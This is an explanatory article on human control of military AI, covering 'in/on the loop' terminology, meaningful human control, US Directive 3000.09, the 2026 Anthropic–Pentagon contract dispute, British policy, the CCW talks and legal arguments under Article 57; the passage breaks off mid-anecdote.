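# Human Control of Military AI: The Operator's Decision or the Institution's Design

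## What do "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean?

Human control of military AI concerns how people direct, limit and answer for the use of force when software finds the targets or carries out the attack. Since about 1980, navies have had automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces now also use AI to sift surveillance data and propose targets, and some weapons can search for targets themselves. Most rules on the subject put a person in a position to approve an attack or stop it. Critics reply that this person often cannot control the outcome, and that control lies in how an armed force designs, tests and corrects its systems. Both sides use terms that developed around one operator and one weapon, though even an ordinary air strike involves many more people.

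### One air strike, step by step

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, followed a routine strike in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An F-16 with a pilot on board attacks a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by satellite signals to coordinates fixed in advance. If the mission follows NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out in detail, it passes these decision points:

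| Decision point | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body | Which kinds of target planners may consider at all |
| Guidance | The commander | The objectives, and guidelines for choosing targets |
| Target development | Intelligence staff | What the compound is, where it stands and why it matters to the enemy |
| Validation | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander | Whether the compound is a lawful target and the rules of engagement allow an attack |
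| Approval | The commander and headquarters staff | The weapon, the acceptable civilian harm, and the compound's rank on the list of approved targets |
| Permission in flight | Tactical command, or the pilot where the risk to civilians and friendly forces is low | Whether the attack goes ahead |
| Release | The pilot | The moment at which the bombs fall |
| Assessment | The pilot, then staff with further intelligence | What the bombs hit |

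The pilot joins the process late and knows the compound mostly from documents, which give a description, coordinates, aim points, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and a weather forecast. In Ekelhof's example, the forecast is for cloud and heavy rain at night, so the pilot will probably never see the target. The pilot flies within range, waits for the computer to indicate the best moment and presses the release switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or assess whether the strike is lawful during the flight. To be confident that it is lawful, the pilot has to trust the chain of command, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance.

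When a target turns up too late for the planning cycle, the same kinds of checks happen more quickly, and the pilot may take off with only the coordinates of an area to patrol. Ekelhof notes that pilots on such missions sometimes do not know what type of target they are attacking.

### In, on and off the loop

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that "the loop" is a loose name for a decision-making process. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each output of a system before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A human is *off the loop* when the system selects and attacks targets with no human input or supervision at the time.

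Suppose an armed force sends a drone to search an area for enemy vehicles of a certain type. If the drone reports each vehicle and waits for permission to fire, the person who answers is in the loop. If it fires unless a supervisor cancels the attack, the supervisor is on the loop. If it has no link to any supervisor, humans are off the loop, even though people chose the area, the type of vehicle and the launch time.

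*Preposition Salad* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) found that academia, government and industry use the loop terms inconsistently, which makes it unclear what kind of oversight they intend. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which covers AI systems in general, offers a finer classification. It replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether the process would produce an output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and stands in the loop. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the output, the person is a "switch" and stands on the loop. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, whereas an older, influential scale of automation puts a computer that acts once a human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes in time.

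They also divide on-the-loop control by timing. A supervisor may watch in real time, a reviewer may read logs afterwards and correct the system's future behaviour but not the decision already made, or someone may set limits before the system runs and revise them based on how it behaves. Their example of the third is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to correct but whose sensitivity a person can adjust. The people who set the drone's search area could count as on the loop under this classification, provided they can inspect its behaviour and revise the limits, but in common military usage they are off the loop. Some disagreements about whether a weapon is "under human control" arise because people classify control differently.

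Two more of their points apply to the F-16. First, who is in the loop depends on the process. The pilot is in the loop for releasing the bombs, and the staff and commander who approved the choice of compound are in the loop for that choice. Second, we can infer little about a person's judgement from their causal position. A compulsory signature is a gate even if someone signs routinely. Of two people in the same position, one may reach a view independently of the machine while the other sees the situation only through its display, and only the first is much use as an independent check.

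### Weapons that attack and software that advises

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), forces have generally used such weapons against plainly military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under human supervision, though those constraints are loosening. An autonomous weapon may therefore operate with a human on the loop or with no human supervision.

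"Selects" is ambiguous here. As Sari points out, autonomous weapons are usually assumed to find objects that match a profile people have defined, rather than invent their own categories of target. One can say that the machine selects the target, since it picks out a particular vehicle, or that human and machine select it together, since a person decided to attack vehicles of that kind.

A *decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who decide whether to attack. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks sources before it generates an alert, for example to confirm that a flagged telephone is at a given address. Neither system applies force, and a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and any attack. This difference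 matters legally because autonomous weapons fall under the rules on weapons as such, while software that only advises is, on Sari's account, not a weapon.

A decision-support system therefore keeps a human in the loop by definition. Sari adds that automation can still reduce the person's role to confirmation. An analyst who approves a long list of machine-generated targets is in the loop, while an officer who supervises a Phalanx is only on it, but the labels do not show which of them exercises more judgement.

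### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of an argument over British policy. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described "only a small technical step" to an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensors, and said this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles appropriately. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on the control of weapons, set the two statements side by side.

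The paper observed that someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone would cover even a fully autonomous weapon. The word "meaningful" rules out that reading. Article 36 (2015) later told members of Parliament in a briefing that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

The 2013 paper set out three minimum requirements for meaningful human control. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive act. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to individual attacks. One attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful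 if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

The F-16 pilot meets the requirement for a positive act, but Ekelhof finds it arguable whether the pilot meets the one for information. The pilot releases a known weapon against a known target, but does so on a computer's cue and without seeing anything. Article 36's founding text makes this less of a problem, because it requires planners as well as operators to have information and so never made control depend on the operator alone.

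The term "meaningful human control" spread quickly. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that humans must retain "meaningful control" over weapons. Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recounts that by 2014 meaningful human control was a central theme of talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose expert group negotiates on autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, coined the term and refined it with the researcher Heather Roff. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* lists the elements they stressed, including predictable technology and a chance for people to intervene in time.

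*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over its selection and attack functions, or over each attack. States still have no agreed definition. The CCW talks of November 2026 ended in a deal to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the deal left open whether any future measures would be binding.

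### What the human is there to do

Part of the trouble is that people want a human involved for different reasons. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2025) calls for a taxonomy of the ways humans can exert control. A PRIO (2025) summary of the article gives the taxonomy's three parts: the *purposes* of human engagement (why anyone wants a human there), its *types* (what the human does) and its *targets* (what exactly the policy governs). The purposes are the best developed. Davidovic (2023) sets them out in an earlier article, *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, and each puts the human in a different place.

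If the purpose of human control is **accuracy**, a person should be involved wherever they reduce errors, and only testing can show where that is. For some tasks, such as defence against a swarm of drones, there may be no point during the attack at which a person's involvement is useful.

**Accountability** leaves more freedom, because an organisation can assign responsibility to developers, buyers or commanders, even somewhat arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. If the worry is **moral agency** (that a machine cannot reason morally, or that death by machine violates human dignity), most accounts require a human as the last link before the killing. Davidovic adds two purposes that matter less in war: the consent of the people a system affects, and public trust in an institution, for which the appearance of control may be enough.

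Lawfulness is not a separate item on Davidovic's list, but it is central to much of the military debate. Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, recur throughout. *Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 stresses that nobody can state exactly where harm becomes excessive, so the rule calls for moral judgement and cannot be reduced to software testing. *Precautions* oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. Staff planning a strike on a known compound can verify the target before take-off. Sari argues that nobody can complete this check when launching a weapon that finds its own target vehicles,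 because the duty concerns the particular object attacked, which is not yet known.

Two related terms concern who is responsible after something goes wrong. Under *command responsibility*, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A *responsibility gap* exists when a machine contributes to a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that truly autonomous weapons would create such gaps because programmers could not foresee what the weapons did, commanders could not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

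### Two positions, and many mixtures

On one view, control requires an informed person to decide on each attack while the decision can still change the outcome. Rules about who designed or tested the weapon may help that person but cannot replace the decision. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, starts from the premise that until now only humans have made life-and-death decisions.

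The opposing view starts from attacks like the F-16's. Ekelhof argues for asking how the military organisation ensures control over the critical targeting decisions, and suggests that whether the pilot exercises meaningful control may be the wrong question. That control is "distributed" across many people and stages, and a treaty based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. Roff, who had helped develop the original concept, came to a similar concern. According to Project Ploughshares, Roff later held that processes, rules and institutions can maintain control over force without anyone physically controlling the weapon, and that requiring physical control may favour older weapons that do more harm.

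Few authors hold either view without qualification. Ekelhof still treats meaningful human control as a possible threshold for acceptable conduct, provided it takes account of the whole targeting process. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that in many situations forces may lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if the state follows steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to use the weapon in the circumstances of the moment. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, write that in current AI-assisted targeting, human oversight nominally meets the in-the-loop requirement, but incentives, opaque systems and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it) undermine that oversight. A defender of the operator's decision can accept this and ask for operators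 to have more time and better information, which only the institution can give them.

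## What do current rules require of the human operator?

Neither the main American and British policies on autonomous weapons nor any treaty requires a person to approve each attack. The policies mostly set out how armed forces should design, test and review weapons so that people can exercise judgement, and do not specify how much judgement is enough. International humanitarian law comes closer to placing a duty on individuals. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar's article on AI-assisted targeting, says that this law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to assess whether it is lawful. States disagree about how much human involvement this takes. Some ask for "sufficient" or "appropriate" involvement, and others for "meaningful" control.

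### Directive 3000.09

The American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is much more detailed than the British one. It is usually known as Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Its central provision requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

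This provision requires designers to make weapons that allow for human judgement, but it does not oblige an operator to judge each target. People who authorise or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The department did not define "appropriate levels" in 2012 and, as the Arms Control Association noted, left the phrase undefined again in 2023.

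The directive classifies weapons by what the operator selects. A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. For American purposes, this settles the ambiguity Sari pointed out in the word "selects". An officer who sends a drone to hunt for a type of vehicle has not selected a target, so the drone is autonomous unless someone must choose among the vehicles it finds before it attacks.

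| Kind of weapon | What the operator does | Is a senior review necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group; the software may find, track and rank candidates and time the shot | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends bases, crewed platforms or drones against equipment such as missiles | Activates the weapon, watches and can stop it | No |
| Autonomous weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment | Activates the weapon | No |
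| Any other autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon, and may or may not be able to stop it | Yes, before formal development and again before use |

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to supervised autonomous weapons. The last row of the table also covers weapons with nobody on the loop, which the directive permits if senior officials agree first. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stressed that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in either the earlier version or the 2023 one.

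Officials still describe the directive as if it required a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that in June 2026 a Defense Department official cited it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true of semi-autonomous weapons. For the others, it is true only in the loose sense that somebody switches the weapon on, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude that sense.

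Most of the directive concerns work done long before an attack. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must analyse unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The military services must train operators and certify that training. The operator's display must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's. Once the weapon is in use, staff collect data on it, test it again after software changes, and monitor its surroundings for changes that require new tests.

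Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so these requirements do not guarantee that a weapon will never attack the wrong target.

In addition to testing, the weapon must pass two senior reviews. Three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. It needs approval again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a plan for testing. At the second, they need evidence from those tests, a completed legal review, and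 a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment change substantially, the weapon must go through the process again from the start.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing. A provision reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI legislation would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. Few weapons may have gone through the review. According to Breaking Defense, a news site, no weapon had needed one as of 2019. The Pentagon declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon when reporters asked in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on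 lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

More significantly, the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so decision-support software such as Project Maven seems to fall outside it unless the software is part of a weapon system. An armed force could therefore meet every requirement of the directive and still use an untested target-recommendation tool.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, tried to impose a stricter rule than the government's own. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI companies' contracts allow "any lawful use" of their products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow use in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous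 Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that on 27 February Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government regards as a security danger, and quickly signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI.

The two demands conflicted. If a contract allows any lawful use, only the law and the department's own policies limit the model, and those policies allow an unsupervised autonomous weapon once it has passed senior review. So the Pentagon could have followed all its rules and still asked for something Anthropic had ruled out.

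Human Rights Watch also worried that Hegseth's January memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement of appropriate human judgement. But the official who spoke to NOTUS in June and the Arms Control Association that summer both still treated the directive as current policy.

President Trump then extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline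 Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is a little narrower because it requires repeated violations, but a company that keeps a limit like Anthropic's now risks losing work well beyond the Pentagon.

The memorandum's reason for this deserves weight. Soldiers need to know that a tool will still work in the middle of a war, and authority over how they use it runs from elected leaders down through the chain of command, where a software company has no place. But this argument is about who sets the limits and does not address whether the directive's limits are strict enough.

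Villar criticises Anthropic's line against fully autonomous weapons from the opposite direction. Villar grants that such a ban may be ethically valuable, but argues that it suggests the main safeguard is a person who authorises the attack. Decision-support systems always have such a person, so the line does not restrict them. The military already uses Anthropic's models in these systems. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran.

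Villar argues that an operator can approve a learning system's target but cannot assess whether it is lawful, because the system gives a recommendation that is ready to act on without the surrounding facts that would show whether it is right. Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends on what they are doing at that moment and in what circumstances. A learning system finds features that occur together in data such as telephone signals and satellite images, and recommends people or objects that share them, without assessing conduct or circumstances. Villar does not have this objection to software that displays the information it has gathered and leaves people to work out which targets are lawful.

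Villar is right about the scope of Anthropic's condition. The claim that these systems *prevent* judgement is less well supported, because Villar bases it on how the software works and doesn't test how operators behave. A headquarters could restore some of the missing context by giving its analysts the underlying images and time to study them. That decision depends on the institution, and neither Anthropic's condition nor the Pentagon's contract terms address it.

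### The revision of the directive in 2026

In the same memorandum, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Tan wrote about the directive's definitions in late July.

As guidance for the update, the memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test their systems, train their staff and make sure that AI is controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify who monitors the system or when. An armed force could satisfy this definition by reviewing last week's attacks and adjusting the software, with nobody watching at the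 moment of attack. This is a purely institutional idea of control, and it is looser than the directive's, which at least requires designers to leave room for an operator's judgement.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the speed. In a letter of 12 June to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an adversary could trigger an incident by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, and that the current text was meant to accommodate new technology.

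Horowitz wanted Congress to put the human role into law, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had just voted for a similar measure in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the Arms Control Association reports. This is a stronger duty than the directive's, which has almost the same wording but asks for weapons that allow people to exercise judgement. The bill would make the department responsible for whether they do.

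According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate human judgement, which would cover at least some decision-support software. It would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Like the directive, however, it does not define appropriate judgement, so the department could count an analyst's quick approval as judgement and claim to comply.

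CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests another way to cover such software, by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive's tests and reviews might apply to the software that proposes targets as well as the weapon that hits them.

### Britain

Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI allowed that involvement to be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the system beforehand, so Britain does not require a person at any particular decision point, despite Lord Astor's promise to Parliament in 2013. A later directive on military AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

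The degree of control that the British formula secures depends on whether someone can inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limits, as Baum and Laux require. Doing so requires information about results. In November 2026, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticised Britain's plans for autonomous targeting over human control, the danger to civilians and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Overton writes for Action on Armed Violence, a campaigning charity, but the complaint about records is persuasive whatever one thinks of the plans, because a ministry that does not record whom its attacks harm has little evidence to show when its limits are wrong.

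An earlier article, *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), raised similar doubts about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. A force that has to ask a contractor how its software works may find it harder to correct the software on its own.

### The UN talks

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced any rules. The CCW is a framework with five protocols on particular weapons, and most governments at its November 2026 Review Conference wanted another on autonomous weapons. But its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

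The expert group had at least settled which weapons the talks are about. The characterisation that Villar quotes largely matches the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but it leaves open what people must do when they use one. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down, with the United States and Russia weakening the text.

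Løvold's account of the conference describes how most states supported a treaty but did not get one. Early in the week, they backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" rather than negotiate, and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only where necessary.

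Supporters of a treaty made concessions overnight from Friday to Saturday. At around 2 a.m. the text still proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, but Jurist, a legal news service, reports the same outcome. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol.

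Jurist also reports the positions states have taken in the talks. The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the majority held that the people who wrote the existing law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, a figure that includes both supporters of a binding instrument and states that were only open to negotiating one.

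Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Løvold's view seems more realistic unless the United States or Russia changes its position, because the same consensus rule will apply in 2028 and both can still veto any protocol.

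The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Its 2021 proposals would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of use, and would require that a human supervisor be able to step in and switch the weapon off. Most of these limits bind the people who design a weapon and plan its use. The supervisor would be on the loop, so even the ICRC's rules would let a machine attack some military objects without a person approving each attack.

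## Why require a human decision at the moment of attack?

Under the ICRC's proposals, a machine could attack some military objects while a supervisor only watches. A stricter rule would require a person to decide on each attack as it happens. Its supporters give five main reasons, which concern morality, law, knowledge, restraint and clarity. Each supports a slightly different rule, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

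Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, sets out a recent version of supporters' demands. The organisation seeks a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons. For software that advises, it joins Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It says states should lift the moratorium only when they can ensure meaningful human control "including with regard to speed and scale", meaning that the work must not exceed what users can mentally handle. Decisions to use force must be informed and deliberate, and the systems must be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also wants common practices for testing, legal review and auditing, so it does not rely on the operator alone for control.

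### Judging the people who will die

The moral argument starts from the claim that killing is acceptable only if it follows from someone's judgement about the people killed. A machine can match a person to a profile, but it cannot bear moral responsibility for the choice. So a human has to make the judgement, close enough to the attack for it to concern the people who actually die. In a 2018 paper quoted by Jensen (2020) in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, the ICRC called for "a sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the weapon's effects in a specific attack. Supporters often frame this as a matter of dignity, because when a weapon kills a man whose sensor readings fit a description, nobody has considered whether he should die.

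The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) objects that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well, and that they wrongly imagine a weapon "deciding" to kill as a person would. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers the second point by arguing that the moral concern is that a machine, however it works inside, takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement. Heller's first point remains, because a frightened soldier who fires at a shape in a window has not judged anyone very carefully either.

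Davidovic's objection is harder to answer. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic 2022) gives the example of a person in enemy uniform carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base. An operator could target this person on those facts, or could set a defence system to attack anyone who meets the same conditions. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two. A supporter of requiring a human decision can reply that an operator who looks at one person is free to hold fire for a reason nobody specified in advance, such as pity or a sense that something is wrong. The reply works only if operators have that freedom and sometimes use it.

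Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, shares the moral concern behind requiring a human decision but doubts that a human presence addresses it, because AI targeting leaves people less time, less understanding and fewer options. The US Army designed its ATLAS system to help tank crews find and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand. The crew still decides, but mostly among "objects of interest" that the software has listed.

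Distance is also a problem for the moral argument. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example never sees the compound, and Jensen notes that artillery crews are often in the same position. If the argument is right, either much of ordinary modern warfare is immoral or someone may make the judgement earlier and elsewhere. The argument is most persuasive for attacks on people, where there is an individual to judge, and much less so for attacks on missiles or radars.

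### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take (reproduced in Quéguiner, 2006, *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*). It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and limit civilian harm, including through their choice of weapons. Under a separate clause, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but the clause does not specify who must cancel or suspend it.

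Article 36 (2016) bases its legal argument on these rules and nearby provisions of the treaty. It argues that the law binds people, and that a machine running a program is not applying the law. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective, and whether something is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time. People must therefore make a legal judgement about each attack in those circumstances. This gives a legal basis to the group's earlier objection to weapons that carry out a series of attacks without a fresh assessment. Because the argument is about whom the law binds, it does not depend on how capable machines become.

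Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that humans should judge attacks at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must apply the law. A general who approves a campaign has not judged the individual attacks within it. If approving the campaign were enough, a commander could find a large operation lawful overall even though it contained many unlawful strikes.

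It is hard to say what counts as one attack. An attack can include several objects, and Roff and Moyes concede that the term has no defined practical limits. A commander might call a three-day hunt for tanks across a province a single attack and make one judgement at the start. Roff and Moyes want a requirement of meaningful human control to prevent the term from being stretched this way. This risk is a good reason to adopt such a requirement, but the need for it also suggests that existing law does not clearly contain one.

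Jensen rejects this inference. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying that a human must perform it, and notes that states have never agreed that a human must. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen also cites the drafting history, in which Switzerland and other states complained that the words "plan or decide" could burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. He reads the phrase as covering everyone from the person who fires to the senior commander who sends the weapon into battle, so he sees no gap in accountability.

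This history supports Jensen's point that the duties extend well beyond the person at the trigger, but it weakens another part of his argument. According to the official commentary he cites, most delegations wanted the provision to cover close combat too, where junior officers may have to make grave decisions about civilians. And everyone in his account who plans or decides is a person. Commanders may rely on a machine's analysis, as they already rely on intelligence staff, but the duty remains with the commander.

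The duty to cancel an attack gives more support to having someone present. Quéguiner reads it as a personal obligation on every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. He imagines a tank driver who has been ordered to destroy a bridge and sees fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver must at least suspend the attack, and cannot assume that the planners allowed for the civilians. But a speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described precautions as a continuous obligation that sometimes lasts into the attack, and only for people with the authority and practical ability to take them. The law also does not ban artillery, even though nobody can recall a shell once it has been fired.

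Article 57 therefore requires a human judgement on each attack but allows people to make it before the weapon finds its target. The dispute is over how long before. Quéguiner says that if time passes between planning and attack, the attacker must update the information, and Sari argues that when a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody can verify an object it has not yet found. These duties weigh heavily against sending a weapon to search a town for a day, but much less against a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

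### What a person may notice

By the time a weapon arrives, the planners' information may be hours or days old. Someone watching the target may see a fighter surrender or children walk into the street, and can then stop the attack. Such monitoring matters most for weapons that search for targets, since their users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

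Quéguiner gives two examples from NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. In one, which NATO described at a press briefing, a pilot had already launched a guided weapon at a radar when he noticed a church beside it. He steered the weapon into nearby woods, where it exploded harmlessly. In the other, NATO aircraft had attacked a convoy several times before planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They paused for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its pilot reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO called off all further attacks.

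Only the church case shows the person at the point of attack correcting the plan. In the convoy case, staff at headquarters raised the doubt, and they could act on it because they had a spare aircraft and the authority to stop.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement and describes a decision he got wrong while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

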